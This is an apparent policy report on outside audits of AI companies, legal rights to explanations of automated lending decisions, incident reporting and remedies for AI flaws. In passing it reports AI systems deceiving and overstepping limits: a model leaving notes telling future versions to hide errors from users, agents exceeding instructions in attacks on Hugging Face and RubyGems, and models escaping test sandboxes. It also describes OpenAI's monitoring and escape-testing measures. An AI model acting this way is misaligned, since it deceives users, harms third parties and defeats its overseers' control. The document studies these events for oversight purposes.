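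The table compares two of the November agreements with the two summer exercises. The entries for Apollo come from Apollo Research's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The entries for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

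| | Hugging Face inquiry | Monitoring review | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | 21 July to 11 August | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Outside staff | Three | Two, accompanied on site | Six | OpenAI approves each person |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; message board | Internal code and documents | Relevant code and data; training records with available reasoning; unfinished versions of models | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected internal tests; past transcripts |
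| OpenAI's staff | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Some technical staff | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What OpenAI can redact | Any non-public information | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can evaluators say that redactions mattered? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
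| Published result | Detailed report | Broad summary | Two reports | Report on released models only |

Of the two summer exercises, the one that gave deeper access allowed less publication. The monitoring reviewers saw OpenAI's code but could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The Hugging Face investigators had to request each dataset, but they could publish at length and say when something important had been cut. The November terms, as written, combine parts of both arrangements.

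Apollo will test four claims, including whether anyone could detect subversion from a model's reasoning. OpenAI had already reported a relevant case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

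METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR may choose its own priorities within that run, and it can sample intermediate versions of the model and read the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed in October. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed.

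Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internals, will watch OpenAI's training runs and help debug them. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This work is useful to OpenAI, but it is not an audit of the company. thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

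### Secrets, security and the September promise

AI companies reasonably worry that evaluators working inside them could carry proprietary information to rivals, since evaluators may change employers or examine several companies. OpenAI's protocols for the new assessments include a secure site, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. In the monitoring review, both researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

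Security can also justify delaying disclosure, because a full account of the flaws in a monitoring system would help people exploit them before the company fixed them. But this is only a reason to withhold the details of a flaw until it is fixed. It is not a reason to stop evaluators from saying that a redaction affected their conclusions, since rivals and hackers gain almost nothing from knowing that.

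The cap of thirty excerpts is harder to assess. Another seventy short passages would be useless to a rival as training material, because distillation needs reasoning in bulk. The omitted passages might still reveal something about how OpenAI trains or runs its models, but only someone who has read them could judge whether they do.

Critics of the November agreements compare them with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones,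 whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that an independent inquiry would not give the company the final say over so much of its scope.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

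Transluce, one of the assessors, concedes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It remains uncertain whether the pilots will become what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that trade secrets prevent outside inspection. She told The New York Times, in a report republished by The Indian Express, that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. That is good evidence that confidential inspection is feasible. But evaluators without a legal right of entry, which a statutory audit can provide, have to negotiate for access, and OpenAI could have refused to sign any agreement.

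### Three dismissals

OpenAI also fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

The three researchers say the structure of the November agreements makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and they regard the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, a lead author of the position paper on monitoring chains of thought, recalls that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked his colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given what Altman had publicly promised, and nobody had a good answer.

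These accounts are compatible. OpenAI may have enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule, and its terms for evaluators may still be too restrictive. Employees who know of the dismissals have a reason to be guarded with outsiders, even if the dismissals were justified. Apollo's terms are likely to reinforce this. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee would have to raise doubts about a safety claim with OpenAI's knowledge, which is hardest for the people an evaluator most needs to hear from.

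### What an auditor needs

Auditors need raw records and a say in which ones they receive. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. These showed what the intruding agents did, but not what share of agents intruded, because the set left out agents that didn't. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. From these, the investigators could work out that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part in the attack. This set still leaves out the many thousands of agents that never found the board, so it cannot show how often agents cheated alone.

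She also needs employees who can tell her where a dataset came from and what is missing from it. The investigators used their interviews partly for this, and they received the larger set of transcripts because they had raised problems with the earlier one. Von Arx similarly says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. A list of approved employees works poorly for that, because the company has to guess in advance who knows something useful.

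Six days were barely enough for the inquiry. Cotra said that the team's view of the incident changed in big ways over the three visits, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that until the third visit they took "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in some project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, its report would have misunderstood one of the main participants.

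An investigator's tools should not depend entirely on the company she is examining. OpenAI raised its usage limits for the investigators, which allowed them to read so much so fast, but they still had to rely on a model implicated in the attack. A competitor's model would be less likely to favor the models under investigation because they would not be copies of it, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system read its models' raw reasoning. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines might avoid both problems if it were good enough at the work. Transluce has permission to use some of its own tools.

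An evaluator can refuse a fee and still not be fully independent. METR accepted no payment beyond the free credits, and the Hugging Face report is plainly not a whitewash. Yet the report acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Even an honest evaluator will feel this pressure if she needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the policy institute GovAI and elsewhere, recommends continuous assessment, which would at least mean that evaluators did not have to win access again after each critical report.

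Outside investigators need the right to report on the systems that matter, including those a company uses only internally. Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so it could not have told the public anything about the research model behind some 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. It will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which it can also take disputes. It will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which takes little effort to produce and shows readers what the investigators could not examine. GovAI wants detailed public reports at least every quarter, along with clear ways to escalate a concern. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's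 decisions.

The four November assessments deal with deception, subversion and loss of control, not discrimination. Those were the pressing subjects after a summer in which OpenAI also paused some of its training. An evaluator at OpenAI could spend four months reading raw reasoning without seeing a loan decision. Testing for an effect of the electrician's surname would still require the instructions and applications held by her bank.

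## What the law lets regulators and affected people see

The evaluators at OpenAI had to negotiate for everything they saw, but the law in both the EU and the United States requires the electrician's bank to explain its decision to her. Neither jurisdiction gives her a general right to see the model's chain of thought. Both require the bank's stated reasons to match how it really decided, but neither has a routine way to check that they do. Regulators can demand much more than applicants can, although the EU's main record-keeping duties for lending systems don't start until December 2027.

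### An applicant in Vienna

Suppose the electrician lives in Vienna and wants the loan for herself, not her business. Her oldest right comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), if a decision about her is solely automated and has serious effects, she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". She asks the bank, because it decides how to use her data, and it normally has a month to answer.

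In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for a bank to argue that a loan officer made the decision and the model only advised him. By the same reasoning, the rule on automated decisions probably still applies if the officer approves whatever the model recommends, but it might not if he weighs each file himself.

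In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people must be told about automated decisions, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, also known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had turned away a customer because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency told her too little, and a second court asked the CJEU what would be enough. The CJEU answered that the agency must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula does not meet that requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might.

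In effect, "actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful. If the bank sends the electrician the model's sentence about irregular income, it has met the duty only if irregular income really drove the refusal. The raw chain of thought may also be long and muddled, and it records only one run of the model, while the Court requires an account of the procedure. She would learn more about the procedure from the bank's instructions to the model and the share of recommendations that its officers overrule, both of which the bank can supply without the AI company's help.

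The Court's suggestion about different data resembles a swap test, but it lets the bank choose which change to report. Hinns and colleagues showed how a lender can exploit that choice. An honest bank could rerun her application with another surname. If her true chance of refusal were 43% with her own surname and 38% with the other, the bank would need about 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The bank could afford that many runs for a short text, but the judgment doesn't require them.

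Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. It rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A regulator or judge could therefore read material that the applicant never sees. But if the bank uses an AI company's model, it may hold only an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and the Court did not decide whether the AI company would have to decrypt it.

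Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her personal data. In 2017 the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and a stored summary that calls her income irregular looks much the same. She therefore has a good claim to any readable reasoning in her file, even if it would explain the refusal poorly. That reasoning could show her that the model mistook her tax refund for a debt. If the bank left the model on a default setting that returns no summary, it has no reasoning to give her.

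Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised consumer credit directive has required national laws to go further. Even when a loan officer actually made the decision, a borrower whose assessment involved any automated processing can ask for an explanation of the processing's logic and its effect on the decision, give their own view, and have a person review the result.

### A right with two possible starting dates

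Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a similar right for a wider range of decisions. A person seriously affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right applies whether or not a human made the final decision. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include judging a person's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

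It is not entirely clear whether the right has taken effect. In 2026 the EU passed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The Commission had wanted the date to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and Council insisted on a fixed date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte stresses in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the package postponed only particular duties and left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged.

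The postponed duties are in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading the right has applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes a credit system "high-risk" is also in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Both readings are defensible, and only a court can settle the question. The answer matters little to the electrician, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law gives no such right, and the credit directive already gives her one. It may matter much more to a rejected job applicant.

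Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought could not satisfy Article 86 by itself. The AI system's role in the decision depends on what the bank did with the recommendation, which the chain of thought does not record.

### An applicant in Ohio

If the electrician and her bank are in Ohio, the main rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders have had to give reasons under the act since the 1970s. The bank must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

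The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", which is close to the CJEU's wording. But the bank does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The regulation's sample form has boxes for "temporary or irregular employment" and "length of residence", and the bank might tick those two and explain nothing more.

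Even with a simple scoring formula, lenders can honestly give different principal reasons, because the commentary offers two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Here are some invented points for the electrician.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
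|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiness of income | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Time at address | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 19 | 23 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she is furthest behind on time at address (7 points), then income (6), and debt isn't a reason. Compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on income (14 points), then time at address (9) and debt (3). Two banks using the same formula could therefore send her letters giving different reasons, and both would comply with the law.

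A language model that reads free text has no such points. Regulation B treats any method that isn't statistically derived and validated as a judgmental system, and the reasons must then relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. That rule works for a loan officer who studied the file, but poorly for one who only glanced at the model's recommendation. The bank will be tempted to copy the model's stated reason into the letter, and if that reason is unfaithful, the letter will be inaccurate without anybody at the bank knowing.

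This could easily happen. In the earlier swap tests, Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever cited ethnicity when changing the ethnicity reversed its decision, so letters based on its text would almost never mention ethnicity. Regulation B forbids lenders from omitting a principal reason, but it doesn't require them to test for reasons the model never wrote down.

If the bank relied on a credit report, a separate federal law entitles her to a free copy and the name of the agency that supplied it, so that she can dispute errors. She has no comparable right to inspect the model's reasoning. She could try to obtain it by suing the bank, but a judge would have to decide whether its value as evidence justified the expense and the disclosure of the AI company's secrets.

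### What lenders must keep

An applicant's lawyer or a regulator can use only the records that still exist. American lenders must keep an application, and any other recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. That would seem to include a reasoning summary that the loan officer read. The rule doesn't require the bank to create records, so it wouldn't seem to cover a summary the bank never requested.

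The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically so that others can trace problems. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, although banks may have to keep them longer under financial law. The Act specifies minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. A lender could probably comply by recording the date, model version, application and recommendation, without the reasoning.

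Such a log would still let a statistician compare refusal rates and, if the same model remained in use, repeat the decisions in a swap test. She could do less with even a thousand summaries. But six months is a short time to detect a small bias that nobody suspects until complaints accumulate.

Some banks may be surprised to find that they are responsible for the log. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use can become the provider of the resulting system, with most of the paperwork that role requires. This probably applies to a bank that writes its own lending instructions for another company's model. The AI company must give the bank documentation of the model's abilities and limits, but the Act does not require it to hand over the raw reasoning.

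Financial supervisors already expect firms to prove that they control tools they didn't build. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published guidance on AI in 2021. It wants regulators to make firms name a senior manager responsible for an AI system, test the system away from live business before using it, and monitor it afterwards. Compliance staff should understand the system well enough to challenge it, and contracts with suppliers should set performance measures and remedies. The guidance is not binding and concerns investment firms, so it would not protect the electrician directly.

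Canada's guideline is closer to her case. From 1 May 2027, the federal banking supervisor, OSFI, will expect banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and have someone independent of the developers review them. The guideline covers AI models and models bought from outside suppliers. An OSFI examiner can therefore ask a bank for evidence that its lending model works as intended, and the model's sensible-sounding paragraphs are not such evidence. However, the guideline has no fixed test for bias, so a bank that never thinks to vary surnames could present a thorough file that contains nothing about bias.

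### What the European Commission has used so far

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models like the one underlying the bank's system, and national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build on such models (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Obligations for the models' developers began on 2 August 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), and the power to enforce them followed a year later.

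Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can order a developer to hand over documents and other information. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a large-scale risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, and this can include access to the source code. The wording is broad enough to cover an interface that returns raw reasoning, though the Act does not mention chains of thought.

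The Commission used the first power, to request information, within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, says the requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission would not name the recipients. None of these accounts mentions the Commission using Article 92 to test a model.

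The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These are more useful for examining a model like those in the Hugging Face attack than for finding a lending bias that arises from one bank's instructions, because the instructions are in the bank's files and a national authority is responsible for them.

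Regulators also depend on companies to tell them when something goes wrong. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but its definition of the term was written for finished systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) explains that the definition covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hack that damages nothing physical may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding.

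OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. It is also doubtful that the reporting duty covers models a company uses only internally, and a model of that kind carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. A model that discriminated against borrowers might fit the definition better than one that hacked a company, because equal treatment is a fundamental right. But a developer can't report discrimination it doesn't know about, and it normally doesn't see a bank's approval rates.

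### American statutes and a voluntary accord

American states have focused their AI laws on catastrophes. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Institute for Law & AI finds the reporting thresholds too high. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. The report must include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not let the office require a technical investigation.

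LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, makes the same complaint about state laws in general, which require reports but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence the company must keep. This gap matters a great deal for chains of thought. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI still had the transcripts and chose to share them. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to have the power to compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish the findings. It would also require developers to preserve evidence for five years.

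Employees might fill part of the gap by warning the state. But Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that the law protects only a vaguely defined group of them, and that developers don't have to report the specifics of a danger before it causes harm. That leaves the warning to individuals who risk their careers by giving it.

Publishing a framework is also a weak duty if nobody checks it. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objected that SB 53 requires no outside verification and sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. By then, legislators in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills with third-party audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law firm Akerman compares it to securities law,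 under which companies must disclose information and the public judges it. Even with an audit, checking that a company followed its own framework does not establish that the framework was adequate.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol on a state register and given the public a way to report misconduct. Certification could bring outsiders into companies that would otherwise refuse them. It could also encourage developers to shop for a lenient certifier, and a register of auditors would do little to prevent that.

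Unlike all of these, the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A company that signs it can give outsiders access sooner than a statute would require, and on terms a legislature might never agree to. It can also stop without breaking any law. An auditor given access under such an arrangement has no independent right to a transcript the company withholds, and a state official has little more right to one under SB 53 as it stands.

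### Must AI stay open to scrutiny?

All of these powers depend on there being something intelligible to inspect. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI companies must not sacrifice "scrutability" for greater capability, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They start from incidents in 2026, including the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems, Anthropic agents that submitted a false tip to a real police department, and a Google model that broke out of a test and hacked several companies.

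*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, since agents as capable as human experts could do things that would be crimes if a person did them. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes this as designing agents to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, possibly as a legal requirement. Much of the law depends on what somebody knew or intended. For example, taking someone's coat because you think it is yours is not theft. Without any view of an agent's reasoning, it would be hard to tell whether it had broken such a law or misunderstood its task.

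The Hugging Face inquiry supports this, because only the agents' reasoning showed that some of them knew they were exceeding their instructions. That evidence would not have existed if OpenAI had used one of the experimental designs that reason in numbers instead of words.

Written reasoning can be unfaithful to a model's underlying reasoning, which weakens it as evidence. Even the industry's own Frontier Model Forum says only that the two are often meaningfully correlated. The earlier evidence suggests that this problem is serious for short lending decisions and much less so for an attack planned over several days. Courts also routinely hear unreliable human testimony and test it against other evidence. Reasoning should therefore be available as evidence, but nobody should be able to clear a system by pointing to it.

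*The Phantom Agent*, a law article from Stanford, argues that courts infer intent from conduct or impute it to serve a purpose, and that legal intent has never simply been a report on someone's inner state. It also argues that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it, much as an employer answers for its staff. If so, accountability doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. For example, a bank that rejects immigrants more often than other applicants without good reason can be liable whatever its model wrote.

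This seems right about who should answer for the harm, and it limits O'Keefe and Winter's claim, but it doesn't show what to repair. In the Hugging Face case, the right fix depended on the agents' motives, which investigators learned from the reasoning. In lending, outcome data provides most of the information needed to choose a fix. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, therefore want more weight on monitoring outcomes.

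Cost is a fair objection to some kinds of scrutiny. Storing the text is cheap, since the reasoning for a million loan applications, at 1,000 tokens each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. Reading it costs more. The Hugging Face inquiry used roughly $300 of computing per transcript. The greatest burden would be giving up a more capable design because nobody can read its reasoning. No company will want to do that unless its competitors do too, which is an argument for a common rule. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect monitoring of models' reasoning to matter more as companies put AI to higher-stakes uses, so a rule could begin with those uses and exempt chatbots.

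The CJEU's treatment of trade secrets is a good answer to the worry about secrecy, because it lets a company show an official material it would never publish. But if a regulator can fine the company over a sentence that looks bad in a model's reasoning, the company is still under pressure to tidy the text, even when it stays confidential. Regulators would do better to penalise what the system did, and to require developers to disclose any training that rewarded or punished the reasoning itself.

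### What regulators have and what they lack

A regulator investigating the bank needs a record, access, expertise, the power to act on what she finds, and permission to publish it.

| Need | EU | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Logs for at least six months, from December 2027 | Material used to evaluate an application, for 25 months | No duty to save readable reasoning |
| Access | Commission: documents and model tests. National authorities: documentation and data for high-risk systems | Financial regulators: lenders' files. California: short incident reports | The lender's files and the developer's raw reasoning fall to different authorities |
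| Expertise | 60-member panel for general-purpose models | Varies by agency | Little of it is aimed at lending |
| Power | Orders and fines, with high-risk rules postponed | Strong over lenders, weak over AI developers | Internal-only models are a doubtful case in the EU |
| Publication | Training-data summaries; findings mostly at the Commission's discretion | Safety frameworks; annual totals of incidents in California | No duty to publish error rates or swap-test results for lending models |

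The access gap matters less for the surname effect, because regulators can test for it without the raw reasoning. In most EU countries, a bank's financial supervisor will also enforce the AI Act against its credit systems, so one office can obtain the instructions, applications and decisions and run swap tests. New York's regulator investigated the Apple Card without any AI law.

She does need the same model, however. AI companies replace their models every few months and retire old versions, and a swap test on the new model is not conclusive evidence about last year's refusals. The AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep technical documentation for ten years, but neither it nor Regulation B makes anyone keep the model working. By the time the electrician's complaint reaches a regulator, the bank may still have her application, but there may be nobody outside the AI company who can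 run the model that refused it.

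## What can be done about a known flaw, and whether it works

Suppose the electrician complains while the bank still has her application and can still run the model that refused it. A swap test shows that surnames like hers raise the refusal rate by five percentage points. The bank and the authorities that supervise it can respond in eight ways, listed in the order they would normally consider them.

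| Response | Who can order it | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | Bank, AI company, regulator | A repeat of the test by someone else | The version at fault no longer runs |
| Report it | Nobody needs to | Steps that let others reproduce it | The report reaches people who can't act |
| Limit use | Bank, AI company, regulator | A credible risk, even with no known cause | The company lifts the limit too early |
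| Correct it | Bank for its instructions, AI company for a closed model, regulator for either | A fix that passes new tests | The bias survives or moves to another group |
| Withdraw the model | The same, or a court | A breach of law, or harm that nobody can fix | The replacement is no better |
| Reopen decisions | Bank, regulator, court | Logs of whom the faulty version refused | The bank has deleted the logs |
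| Compensate | Bank, regulator, court | A loss and its cause | Nobody can tell which refusals the flaw caused |
| Penalise | Regulator, court | A breach of a legal duty | Hiding the flaw costs less than admitting it |

Researchers have seldom followed a flaw from discovery to repair, and the best follow-up studies cover face-analysis software and hiring tools, not language models. Companies named in an audit of face-analysis software quickly improved their products. A New York City law required employers to publish audits of their hiring tools, but it produced very few audits.

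### Confirming and reporting

A second tester should repeat the swap test on new applications before anyone acts on it, because chance or careless rewriting may have inflated the first result. The manufacturer of the hospital program similarly confirmed the racial gap on its own patient data. Confirmation can become a way to stall, so the bank should set a deadline for it.

If the surname effect comes from the bank's instructions, telling the bank may be enough. If it comes from the AI company's model, other lenders may have the same problem, and only the AI company knows who they are. Software security has long had routines for telling affected parties about flaws, and Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that general-purpose AI needs them too. They propose that people who find flaws file a standard report that identifies the system and explains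 how to reproduce the problem. AI companies would run disclosure programmes covering many kinds of flaw, not only conventional security holes. Shared infrastructure would pass reports to other companies, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on its competitors'.

They also want legal protection for people who report flaws. An AI company's terms of service may forbid the probing that finds flaws, so a researcher risks losing her account or facing a claim under computer-crime or copyright law. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow published rules, such as leaving other customers' data alone. It would help someone running a swap test, because sending a model thousands of nearly identical loan applications can look like distillation.

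The promise binds only the company that makes it. It wouldn't protect a bank employee who hands over loan files, or an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement with another firm. Longpre's paper is a proposal and includes no test of whether such programmes get more flaws fixed. Bias may be harder to resolve this way than a security hole. An engineer can show that a break-in no longer works, but a company told of a five-point gap may reply that it considers the gap acceptable.

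### Limiting use: OpenAI's two pauses

A company can restrict a system before finding out what is wrong with it. The bank could let the model approve loans but not refuse them, and send the remaining applications to a loan officer who doesn't see the model's recommendation. Applicants with immigrant surnames would still wait for an officer more often than other applicants (43% against 38%), but the model could no longer reject them.

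OpenAI restricted its training after the Hugging Face attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports that the company first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let runs resume case by case under tighter controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which added on 1 September that some smaller experiments were still on hold.

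OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. The new monitoring starts with the model's activations at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which also read the available reasoning. If the investigators report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because it makes doubt a reason to stop. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the computing it monitors.

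The repairs did not prevent another escape. In August OpenAI said it was designing its network controls so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* linked the decision to agents that had overstepped their instructions on US government websites, and reported that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

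Both pauses have ended. The second lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

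The second pause therefore led to real repairs. But OpenAI chose when to stop, what to fix and when to restart, and it announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. OpenAI says the first pause followed from its own commitment to slow down when it can't make a system safe enough, but a company can reinterpret such a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient.

Companies can also delay development without a known flaw. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

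### Correction after a public audit

The best-known evidence that publicity leads to correction comes from programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested such programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. The programs rarely misclassified lighter-skinned men but misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

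Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then studied the effect of that audit in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They ran the same 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Europe through the three companies' updated programs. For comparison, they also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Same, follow-up | Overall error, follow-up |
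|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

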